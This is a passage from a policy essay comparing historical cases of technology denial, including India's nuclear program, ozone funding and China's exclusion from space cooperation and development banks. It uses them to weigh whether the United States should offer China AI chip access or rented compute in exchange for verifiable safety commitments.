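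India's isolation had gaps, as the chip controls have had. Until 1992 the NSG let its members sell India a reactor if inspectors could check that plant. According to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, France and China supplied fuel for the American-built Tarapur station in the 1980s and 1990s, and Moscow agreed in 1988 to supply two large reactors. In 1992, at American urging, the NSG stopped nuclear sales to any country that did not put all its nuclear material under safeguards, except the five recognised nuclear powers. India could still trade if it gave up its weapons, but it refused and tested several more devices in 1998.

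Meanwhile, India learned to do almost everything itself, from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel. Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits Indian engineers with building plants to enrich uranium and make heavy water, and with enlarging their reactor design from 220 megawatts to 540 and then 700, though it also stresses how much foreign help the programme received. Self-reliance limited how much power India's reactors produced. Until the mid-1990s they produced a smaller share of their potential output than almost any others in the world, and a uranium shortage cut output again from 2008 to 2010.

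The terms changed when President George W. Bush's administration decided that it wanted India as a counterweight to China. The two governments agreed on nuclear cooperation in July 2005, and in September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its 1992 rule. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), it did so by consensus, with China among the participants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had promised:

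- It would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors.
- It would keep its voluntary halt on nuclear tests.
- It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.
- It would bring its export rules into line with the NSG's.

In return, members could sell India nuclear goods for its civilian plants. India kept its weapons, and by the end of 2014 it had 14 reactors under safeguards.

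India turned down nuclear trade for more than a decade when it required giving up its weapons, and accepted it about three years after the requirement was reduced to inspections of civilian plants. It stood to gain much the same both times, so the easier terms probably mattered a great deal. But Hibbs notes that India had also come to want closer ties with Washington and increasingly saw itself as one of the world's nuclear haves. Even on the easier terms, the agreement nearly brought down India's government.

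India then went further than the deal required. For three decades it had condemned the NSG as an unjust cartel, yet in 2016 it applied to join. It also entered three other supplier groups with American support:

- the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in June 2016;
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, on 8 December 2017, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017) records;
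- the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, on 19 January 2018, according to the Australia Group (2018).

The NSG still has not admitted India. In *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament that the application was still under consideration and that the government had no plan to sign the NPT in order to join. Slovakia's prime minister endorsed India's bid in June 2026, according to ANI's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

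China has been a major obstacle to India joining the NSG. It wants membership criteria that would apply to every country outside the NPT, including its ally Pakistan. PTI (2018) pointed out that China belonged to none of the three groups India had just entered. India follows the NSG's rules and gets trade in return. The NSG's chair consults India about rule changes, but India has no vote on them. China also follows missile rules it cannot help write, but without getting trade in return.

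The trade has been worth less than either side expected. Hibbs reports that India planned 12 nuclear power plants with American and French companies, and that none had materialised by late 2024. The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to heavy claims after an accident. Parliament replaced that law only in December 2025, and in PTI's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026), the head of the American nuclear industry's lobby group describes 20 years of lost momentum. India did get uranium, and by 2017 its inspected reactors were running at rated capacity on imported fuel.

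Membership has not made India an easy partner either. An official from an NSG government told Hibbs that India had "been difficult" inside the three groups.

In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology supply-chain initiative that pledges to stop the smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Exporters had once united to isolate India. The Associated Press' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains* (2026) described the move as a sign of warming relations with Washington. India still has nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT, so its changed relationship with the United States explains its admission better than any change in its weapons policy.

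### An earlier case of compute denial

India also had trouble buying computers. In November 1987 a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), India's upper house, that the United States would let India buy a Cray XMP-14 supercomputer but not the more powerful XMP-24. He said the smaller machine met India's needs.

India began a programme to build its own supercomputer that same year. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the main motives were delays in getting a Cray for weather forecasting and confidence in Indian engineers. The United States had also blocked the use of Cray machines in space and nuclear research, so India's main nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory built their own. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that C-DAC, the public body set up for the programme, had sold 30 of its PARAM computers since 1991.

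Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. A later sale of a Cray to India also fell through, and *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) records two reactions. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" that hurt both American business and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, thought that India's need to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". They agreed on the facts, but Workman judged the policy by lost sales and influence, while Milhollin judged it by the time and effort India had to spend.

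When Cray returned to the Indian market, the head of C-DAC suspected the Americans of trying to hold back his industry. "They don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here," he told Down To Earth. Relaxing a control can therefore also cause resentment, at least among domestic producers who grew while it shielded them from competition. The episode is weak evidence on whether states denied technology accept norms, because Washington was not offering India the bigger Cray in return for joining the NPT.

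### Ozone: stricter rules and help to meet them

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-destroying chemicals, which manufacturers then used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India produced some of these chemicals and stayed out at first. They lacked affordable access to the substitutes that foreign companies were developing, although nobody had cut off their supply of the original chemicals.

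When members of the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990, Finland's environment minister, who chaired the opening, called finding money and technology for developing countries a major task, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The governments agreed to ban the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, whereas the original treaty had only required them to halve their use. They also created the first multilateral fund to help poorer countries deal with a global environmental problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990).

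Within a year, 17 more countries had joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the Montreal Protocol's fund "pivotal" in getting developing countries to ratify. When the article was published, the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in over 100 countries. China was the largest recipient and India the second, with about $40 million. That is small for a country of India's size, so the fund was probably not its only reason to join. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals between members and non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost export markets. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) examines why China and India ratified and warns against using the protocol as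 a model for other environmental treaties.

Other features also made this agreement easier than one on AI would be. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so China gave up little by switching, and no government worried that a rival would gain military power by keeping the old coolant. The case is good evidence that outsiders respond quickly to help with the costs of a rule, but it does not show that they would accept a rule that reduces their power.

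### Human spaceflight: fifteen years without an offer

Since 2011 a US law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). The ban applies even when no money changes hands, and Congress renewed it in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) states that NASA can get an exception only with specific authorisation from Congress and the FBI, and criticises NASA's oversight of the ban.

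China's plan for a crewed space station dates from 1992, and it put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, so the ban did not cause the project. It did remove the main alternative, a place on the International Space Station. China launched the first part of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the basic three-module structure in 2022. In 2021 it also agreed with Russia to build a research station on the Moon. China has not signed the exploration principles that accompany Artemis, the lunar programme of the United States and its partners.

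Safety contacts have continued despite the ban, which does not cover most of the US government. The Space Review reports that the US Space Force can warn China when an object may pass dangerously close to Tiangong. Sending a warning takes little effort, and a collision would scatter debris that endangers everyone's satellites. Like a hotline, such warnings are useful even if neither side shares its technology.

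Whether to lift the ban is still debated in Washington. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes an event where officials argued over the question nearly 15 years after the ban became law. A sceptic quoted by The Space Review said that the 1975 American-Soviet mission Apollo-Soyuz was "a product of détente". On this view, governments share technology because relations have already improved, and lifting a ban first would achieve little. If that is generally true, it weakens the lessons of all these cases, because good relations may lead to both access and acceptance of rules.

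### Development finance: too few votes

China belonged to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank throughout this dispute, and its complaint was about votes. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on reforms that would raise China from sixth to third place in voting power, according to *Belligerent US refuses to cede control* (2015). The reforms needed 85% of the votes, and the United States held 16.7%, so they could not take effect until Congress approved them. More than four years later Congress still had not voted, according to the Atlantic Council's *Exit, or Voice?* (2015). It approved the reforms in December 2015.

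By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which it proposed in 2013 and opened in January 2016, the month the IMF reforms took effect.

Experts dispute whether slow reform of existing institutions led China to create the AIIB, much as they dispute whether chip controls led to WAICO. Brookings' *Lessons for the AIIB from the experience of the World Bank* traces the new bank to China's concern that the existing institutions were changing too slowly. Kirk, writing for India's Observer Research Foundation, says a related bank founded by the BRICS countries is widely understood to express shared frustration over voting reform. Roberts (2015), in *Would China Have Launched the AIIB If Congress Had Approved IMF Reforms?*, thinks China would have gone ahead anyway. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, considers the link to the IMF "almost certainly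 wrong", since the IMF is not a development bank and China did not set out to create a rival to it.

That objection doesn't rule out a grievance against other lenders. At the Asian Development Bank, which does much the same work as the AIIB, Japan held 12.84% of the votes and the United States 12.75%, according to Russell, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing. Wikipedia gives China's share as 5.47%. China also had an economic reason for creating the AIIB. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* describes a gap in funding for Asian infrastructure that China proposed to fill. Slow reform probably added to China's reasons and helped it win over other countries, but was unlikely to be decisive.

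China's choice also fits Lipscy's distinction between tasks that many institutions can perform and tasks that few can. China founded a development lender when several already existed, and did not try to replace the IMF as the world's main lender in a financial crisis.

### Cybercrime: outsiders write their own treaty

The Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights and the rule of law, opened the Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001. Members align their criminal laws and help one another's police obtain electronic evidence. Russia and China never joined. Russia belonged to the Council in 2001 and could have signed, but it objected to a clause that lets investigators reach some data in another country without asking that country's government. China had not helped draft the treaty and would have needed an invitation.

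In 2019, the UN General Assembly began work on a different treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had proposed with China's support. The assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. By mid-July 2026 it had 78 signatories, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not India or the United States, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. At the time of the signing, a US official told The Record that the United States was still reviewing the treaty.

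The treaty needs 40 parties to enter into force. By mid-July only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, so it may remain a statement of intent for years.

The outsiders waited until they could shape new rules in a forum where every state has a vote, instead of accepting the older treaty's rules. Many members of the older treaty, including Australia, France and Germany, then signed the new treaty too. Some safeguards may have been lost. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions the criticism that the UN text leaves each government to decide how to protect human rights, including governments that abuse them. This suggests that a parallel AI treaty could bring in more countries by asking less of them.

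### What the joiners had in common

The table compares these cases with China's nuclear and missile record. "Access" means whatever the excluded state wanted from the others, such as reactors, money or votes.

| Case | Own capability first? | Access offered? | Rules changed to suit the outsider? | Parallel institution? | Joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, nuclear | Yes, bomb in 1964 | Yes, reactors from 1981 | No, but the NPT already recognised its weapons | No | Yes, in steps from 1984 to 2004 |
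| China, missiles | Yes | No offer of membership | No | No | No; applied in 2004 and copied the rules |
| India, nuclear | Yes, test in 1974 | Yes, on acceptable terms from 2005 | Yes, 2008 waiver | No | In part; still outside the NPT and NSG |
| China, human spaceflight | Yes, crewed flight in 2003 | No | No | Yes, lunar station project with Russia | No |
| China, development finance | Yes, money to lend | Yes, votes agreed in 2010 and delivered in 2016 | Yes, late | Yes, AIIB | Already a member; stayed |
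| China and India, ozone | Yes, own production | Yes, fund and technology from 1990 | Yes, in 1990 | No | Yes, 1991 and 1992 |
| China and Russia, cybercrime | Not relevant | No known offer | No | Yes, UN convention | Not the Budapest Convention |

A state's own capability does not separate joiners from outsiders, because the excluded state had some capability in every case where the question applies. China joined the nuclear agreements after building the bomb, but it is still outside NASA's partnerships after building a space station. Capability may still affect the terms. After India showed that denial would not stop it from making nuclear weapons, it got an exemption that let it keep them.

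Of the four factors in the table, access fits the outcomes best. Leaving out development finance, where China was already a member, the outsider joined at least in part in all three cases where it had an acceptable offer, and in none of the other three. If offers had nothing to do with joining, three offers spread at random over six cases would match the three joiners only one time in 20. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because access was one of four factors compared and anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended. India's coding as a joiner is also debatable, since a strict reader would say it stayed outside.

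Comparing India's 1992 and 2008 terms is more persuasive, since the country is the same and the goods are nearly the same. The 1992 terms would have required India to give up its weapons, and the 2008 terms did not. China could join the NPT with its arsenal intact, and the ozone fund helped members replace the chemicals they gave up. Under the 2008 terms, the NPT and the ozone fund, outsiders kept what they valued most. The 1992 offer, the only one that required a state to give up its most prized capability in exchange for access, failed.

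The timing also makes China's slow entry into the nuclear agreements look less discouraging. China joined the IAEA just over two years after the American reactor talks began. India received its NSG waiver about three years after its agreement with Washington. China joined the ozone agreement one year after its fund was agreed, and India joined two years after. China took longer to join the NPT, but that decision depended less on reactors. Outsiders seem able to accept rules within a few years once they are offered terms they like, though they may wait a generation for those terms.

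Perhaps states offer access mainly to countries they already want as partners, and those countries would have moved towards the rules anyway. The United States courted India because it feared China, and in the early 1980s it courted China because it feared the Soviet Union. It has made no comparable offer to China in space, where it sees China as a rival. Ozone is the best case against this explanation, because the donors paid China for an environmental reason shortly after the killings around Tiananmen Square, when relations were poor.

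### Does founding a parallel institution mean leaving the old one?

No country left an existing institution in any of these cases. China kept its seats in the IMF, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank after it founded the AIIB, whose articles describe it as a complement to existing lenders. The United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and France decided to join the AIIB in March 2015, to the dismay of the Obama administration, and stayed in the older institutions too.

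Development finance is the only one of these cases that tests whether exclusion makes a country leave a shared institution, because Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention and China was never a partner in the International Space Station. WAICO resembles the UN cybercrime treaty in this respect, since China has never belonged to the network of AI safety institutes.

The founders of all three parallel projects also lacked a satisfactory offer at the time. None of the states that received one in time built a rival body, although the AIIB's founding shows that a promise may not count as an offer if Congress leaves it unratified for five years. The pattern may also reflect how easy it was to create a new body. China had the money for a bank and Russia had the votes for UN negotiations, but no one would have gained much from a rival NPT.

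### What kind of cases are missing?

These cases are here because they are well known, and exclusions usually become well known when the excluded state is large and resists for a long time. Denial that works quickly leaves little to study, so a list of famous holdouts makes denial look less effective than it is. South Korea, for example, was looking into nuclear weapons in the early 1970s but ratified the NPT in 1975 under pressure from the United States and Canada. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, which China does not, so its case is a poor guide to Beijing's behaviour.

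Most outsiders eventually join a widely supported treaty, although the famous cases suggest otherwise. When India tested its nuclear device in May 1974, only 79 states had ratified the NPT, according to the World Nuclear Association. The total is now 191, so 112 states joined later, and only a handful remain outside. The Montreal Protocol grew from 46 original signatories to 198 members.

But we can learn little about denial from these totals. Many of the later members became independent only after 1974, and most had no weapons programme to give up. A country such as Fiji got some benefits from the NPT and gave up almost nothing. A useful count would include only states that had a serious capability of their own and had lost access to foreign technology because of it. That group is small, and India and China are two of its most prominent members.

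The cases also differ in whether other states kept a country out or the country itself declined to join. Congress restricts NASA's cooperation with China, and the MTCR's members have never agreed to admit China. Russia could have signed the Budapest Convention but chose not to. India was in both positions, because it refused to sign the NPT and the NSG refused to admit it partly for that reason. Better terms might persuade a state that has declined to join, but they would not help one whose rivals won't admit it on any terms. China is in both positions on AI. The United States refuses to sell it the best chips, and China declined to sign the ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit.

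## Should access to chips be offered in exchange for safety commitments?

An exchange could work in principle, but the chips the United States now lets China buy would secure few commitments, because Chinese companies have ordered so few of them. Beijing would value better chips more, but those are the chips American officials least want to sell. The most practical exchange would let Chinese developers rent computing power in return for safety steps that outsiders can see.

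### The case for keeping the lead

Chris McGuire ran much of the Biden White House's technology policy towards China and had earlier negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue alongside "maximum pressure" on export controls.

McGuire gave his reasons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Before October 2022, Biden officials considered managing AI jointly with China. They decided against it partly because they thought the United States could gain a lasting lead. They also believed that Chinese leaders saw arms control as a trick that had helped America win the Cold War. McGuire thinks the United States would have given away its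 technology and got little in return.

McGuire also thinks time favours Washington. He estimates that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei will produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and its own plans imply the gap will grow to 17 times within two years. By 2027 or 2028, China might not have enough compute to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

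Anthropic made a similar case in *2028* (2026), a policy memo published on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The memo argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that if the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also claims that talks with China go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

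Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. It cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. But DeepSeek released that model while the United States was ahead, so an American lead does not by itself make Chinese developers more careful.

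During the May summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would not be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us", according to the news site Domino Theory. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department analysis at the time put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier. Talks could therefore start without the lead that Anthropic wants. A longer lead might still produce better agreements, but nobody has tested that. Bessent may also have been describing Washington's willingness to talk more than Beijing's, since a government finds it easier to discuss limits when it is ahead.

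### The case for trading some of it

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied to Anthropic in a newsletter post quoted by Domino Theory. He objected that the memo does not explain how closer work on safety would continue under "sharper competitive denial". In his view, publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying makes technical talks harder.

Mallaby supported the chip controls in early 2023 and changed his mind after an eight-day visit to China in 2026. He told The Wire China that the people he met there had raised AI safety without prompting, although officials and others in Washington had led him to expect indifference. His roughly 30 conversations are thin evidence about the government's intentions, and his own translator warned him that only an elite shared the concern while the Communist Party mostly wanted to develop AI faster.

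He called the controls "an act of aggression" that had gained the United States a lead of only six months, and said that loosening them in return for a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering". But he would not give them up unilaterally, and he thought talks could begin with the controls in force. He and McGuire agree on how to start but disagree about whether Washington should ever be willing to trade the controls away.

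Mallaby's main worry is open-weight models. Criminals can remove their safeguards, and developers cannot switch the models off once people have downloaded them. His best reply to McGuire is that an American lead does not solve this problem. A Chinese model six months behind the best American one could still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and an American ban on open weights would achieve little if China kept publishing them.

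McGuire makes a good case that China has its own reason to cooperate, since no government wants terrorists to have a model that helps them make biological weapons, and that Washington therefore need not offer chips in return. The United States and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on codes that prevent anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, even while they threatened each other with nuclear attack. He adds that the best open-weight models now come from China, so slowing Chinese AI also slows the progress of open-weight models.

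But the two countries' interests overlap only in part. Mallaby told The Wire China that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and still tolerate its export as open weights, because it might benefit from attacks on Western networks. Chinese companies also use open-weight models to win customers abroad. China would probably report accidents without getting anything in return, but it might want something in exchange for giving up open weights. It may now ask for less, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private.

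McGuire's own aims would also require China to give something up. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as seeking agreements with "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. If China had to give up more than the United States, it would want compensation, and chips are an obvious choice.

Neither camp has strong evidence for its central claim about Beijing. Xi's talks with Trump in Shenzhen count against the claim that denying China chips ends discussion of safety. China is not publicly known to have made any concession after restrictions tightened, beyond its willingness to keep talking, so there is also little evidence that pressure makes it more accommodating.

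### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

Other analysts support safety talks but oppose offering chips in exchange. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal "just as it was rejected in 2024". Singer writes that at that year's Geneva meeting, Chinese officials wanted the export controls lifted, while the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks.

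Singer's account is the nearest thing in the public record to evidence of a Chinese attempt to trade safety cooperation for chips. Singer does not say who proposed the deal or on what terms, so it is unclear whether China made safety cooperation depend on chips or just raised both subjects. By May 2026 the pressure had eased. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major part of the Trump-Xi summit, according to *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

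Singer thinks a deal is unnecessary because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has designed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer proposes that the two governments compare testing methods, such as how to organise red teams, but withhold the prompts that extract sensitive data and any specialised knowledge of biology.

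A package deal might also confirm Chinese suspicions about safety talks. A column in Jewish World Review cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the talks could become another way to contain the country. If China had to accept safety rules to get chips, its officials could easily see the rules as something they had to accept to escape American pressure, and might comply only as long as the chips kept coming. The columnist wants to keep the talks separate from the trade dispute for much the same reason that Xiao Qian wants to separate risks from competition.

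### How an exchange could work

The most detailed design is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sets out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would work with a new International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA. An exchange would go through four steps:

1. Supply. A state that meets the agency's standards may import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Ordinary chips stay outside the scheme.
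2. Commitments. The state makes its developers give notice of their largest training runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests.
3. Checks. Each advanced chip has its own identity number, and sellers record every transfer in a registry. Auditors visit randomly chosen suppliers and data centres to look for missing chips.
4. Breach. Other members stop selling advanced chips to a state that does not comply, and can resume once it does.

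Auditors could also check how a data centre uses its chips without seeing anyone's work. They would send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might fail to reply in time, which would give the auditors a reason to investigate.

Belfield would build the agreement in stages, starting with the registry, then adding random audits, then security features inside the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the final stage. Six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, could supply enough reports to start the registry.

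Belfield argues that China would probably be outside the agency at first because of hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. But the agreement would offer China a way to get the controls loosened if other states could verify its assurances. Present policy offers no such way, and the nuclear record suggests that having one matters.

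The design has a gap when applied to China. Inspectors might confirm that Chinese companies test their models well, but Washington still would not know whether China's army was using the same chips. Washington also intends the controls to limit China's military power and preserve the American lead, and both reasons would remain even if China complied perfectly on safety.

Mallaby's version gives China a larger role. The United States and China would both review powerful models before release and stop developers from publishing their weights. They would then supply AI to other countries on the same conditions, much as the nuclear powers supplied reactors to states that promised not to build weapons. China would help found the system, and looser chip controls might be part of its reward. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, so other governments could detect that breach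 quickly, but they could not undo the damage. They would find it much harder to tell whether a government had reviewed a model properly.

Some designs would restrict everyone's compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop any training run above an agreed size. It would have to cover China to work. Two of its tools would also be useful in exchanging chip access for safety commitments. Sellers could check the identity of their buyers, and chips could need a licence that expires unless the supplier renews it. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly hardware changes, are not ready for use.

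Other proposals focus on sharing the benefits of AI. People sometimes call this idea "chips for peace", after the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Belfield's agency would promote research and access as well as carry out inspections, so members would gain more than permission to buy chips. However, AI chips have military uses, unlike the substitute coolants that the Montreal Protocol's fund helped pay for. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) focuses mostly on developing countries with little compute of their own and suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That offer could be worth a lot to those countries, but China would want more because it has its own laboratories and chipmakers.

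### What would the H200 buy?

The United States has already tested Chinese demand for one chip, Nvidia's H200. It began to consider licences in January 2026, and the Commerce Department later cleared sales to ten large Chinese technology companies, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. In November Bessent still saw few orders, for which there are at least three possible reasons.

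Beijing discouraged purchases of U.S. chips. *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* reports that Chinese companies held back after their government encouraged them to use domestic suppliers such as Huawei. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sales had been completed and that China's policy was an obstacle. Bessent told reporters that China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times. Both men have a reason to blame Beijing, because they would otherwise have to blame their own government's conditions.

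Those conditions could also put buyers off. The United States charges 25% on each sale, in addition to the limit on quantities, the laboratory checks and the duty to disclose remote users. A buyer would also have to consider that Washington might reverse its policy before the next order. These burdens would have mattered to a company even if Beijing had left it free to decide whether to buy.

Chinese companies wanted compute, but they may also have had better ways to get it. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Until November, though, Chinese companies could rent capacity abroad, and McGuire said in the podcast that nothing stopped DeepSeek from training its next model entirely on an American cloud service. A company that could rent newer chips would have had little reason to pay a surcharge for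 H200s and report its customers.

Beijing's discouragement was probably the main cause of weak demand for H200s, because companies that complained of severe shortages still bought little after Washington had approved them. The rental rule will offer a partial test once its grace period ends in February 2027. If H200 orders rise as rented capacity becomes scarcer, rentals probably explain much of the weak demand. If orders stay low, Beijing's policy or the American conditions are the better explanation.

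If China's government turned down H200s to help its own chipmakers, it is unlikely to accept limits on its AI developers in exchange for them. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that chips were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing felt less urgency about winning relief from the curbs. Washington has also weakened its offer by licensing the H200 without asking for safety commitments, so it would have to withdraw the chip before it could trade access for them.

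A more attractive offer would include newer chips, such as Nvidia's B30A, or the machines that make chips. McGuire calls these machines the foundation of the controls. They would also be the riskiest thing to trade, because each could produce chips for years after delivery.

The value of any offer will change over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are becoming less effective as a chokepoint because smuggling is widespread and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Anthropic replies that finding those methods takes a lot of computing power, since researchers have to run many experiments. Anthropic also repeats the 4% estimate for Huawei and expects the figure to fall to 2% in 2027, but its source may be McGuire's analysis, so the two sets of estimates should not count as independent evidence.

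If Chatham House is right, Washington should trade soon, while chips still give it bargaining power. McGuire expects China to need American chips more each year, in which case Washington could get better terms by waiting. Huawei's output over the next two years should help show which view is correct. If output falls, China might offer stronger safety commitments in exchange for chips, but the fall would not make American officials any more willing to sell them.

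### Who goes first?

If China broke a safety commitment, the chips it had already received would keep working. McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that stopping exports would therefore take a few years to have much effect. Belfield's penalty has the same delay, because it takes effect only as the older chips become outdated.

Delivering the chips in batches would reduce the risk that China takes them and then breaks its promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values a year's supply of chips at 12 and loses 1 each quarter by keeping its promises. If all the chips arrive on the first day, China gains nothing more from keeping its promises. If they arrive in four quarterly batches worth 3 each, China avoids losing at most 4 by breaking its promises after the first batch, but gives up the remaining 9. The incentive disappears after the last batch unless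 another delivery is due, so the exchange has to be open-ended. This is possible because new generations of chips arrive steadily.

China worries, conversely, that it could disclose test results or cancel a training run, only for Washington to stop chip deliveries over Taiwan or a trade dispute. It had a similar experience with the American reactor agreement of 1985. Delivering chips in small batches, each after China had completed a safety measure, would help both governments because neither would ever have given much more than it had received.

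The form of access determines what Washington could take back after a breach:

| Form of access | What Washington could stop | What it could not undo | Main drawback for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips at once | Later sales | Use of every chip delivered | Little, once the chips arrive |
| Chips in batches | The next batch | Use of earlier batches | Deliveries may stop for unrelated reasons |
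| Chips with expiring licences | Further use of the chips | Models already trained | A foreign government can disable its hardware |
| Rented chips | All use, almost at once | Models already trained | Monitoring and sudden loss of access |

Renting solves much of the sequencing problem for Washington. McGuire said that if a Chinese developer did all its work on an American cloud, the United States could in effect cut off its access at the press of a button. Mallaby asked how anyone would know which accounts to close, since Chinese companies could rent through front companies, and McGuire conceded that it was complicated. The November rule gives data centres a stronger reason to find out who their customers are. Gomes argues that monitored cloud access keeps more activity where auditors can see it, and that a ban without an alternative sends buyers to smugglers. In one American case, smugglers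 moved Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in about seven months. But even if monitored access were available, people determined to avoid oversight would still look for other suppliers.

Even if a provider could always cut off a developer's access to rented chips, doing so would not affect a finished model that the developer had already copied to its own computers. Safety checks would therefore have to come before or during training, when the provider could still stop the work.

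Beijing may also find rented access unappealing. It discouraged companies from buying H200s because it wanted independence, so it is unlikely to want to depend on data centres that Washington could close overnight. Chinese developers would also worry about exposing their methods to American companies. But Beijing evidently tolerated their rentals abroad before November, so there is probably more demand for rented access than for another H200 licence.

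Washington could try this under the November rule, which already has officials review rental licences case by case. It could let one Chinese developer rent a large cluster for six months and renew the licence only if the company carried out agreed safety tests and shared the results. This would still narrow the American lead, as McGuire would object, but by a limited and known amount. If the trial failed, the developer would have had six months of rented computing power rather than permanent possession of the chips.

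The two governments would first need to agree on the safety tests. Singer describes both countries' current tests as new, technically complex and largely unstandardised, so it would be easy to dispute whether a developer had met a licence condition written today. The narrow talks on testing that he recommends would be useful on their own, and any later exchange of compute for safety commitments would depend on their results.
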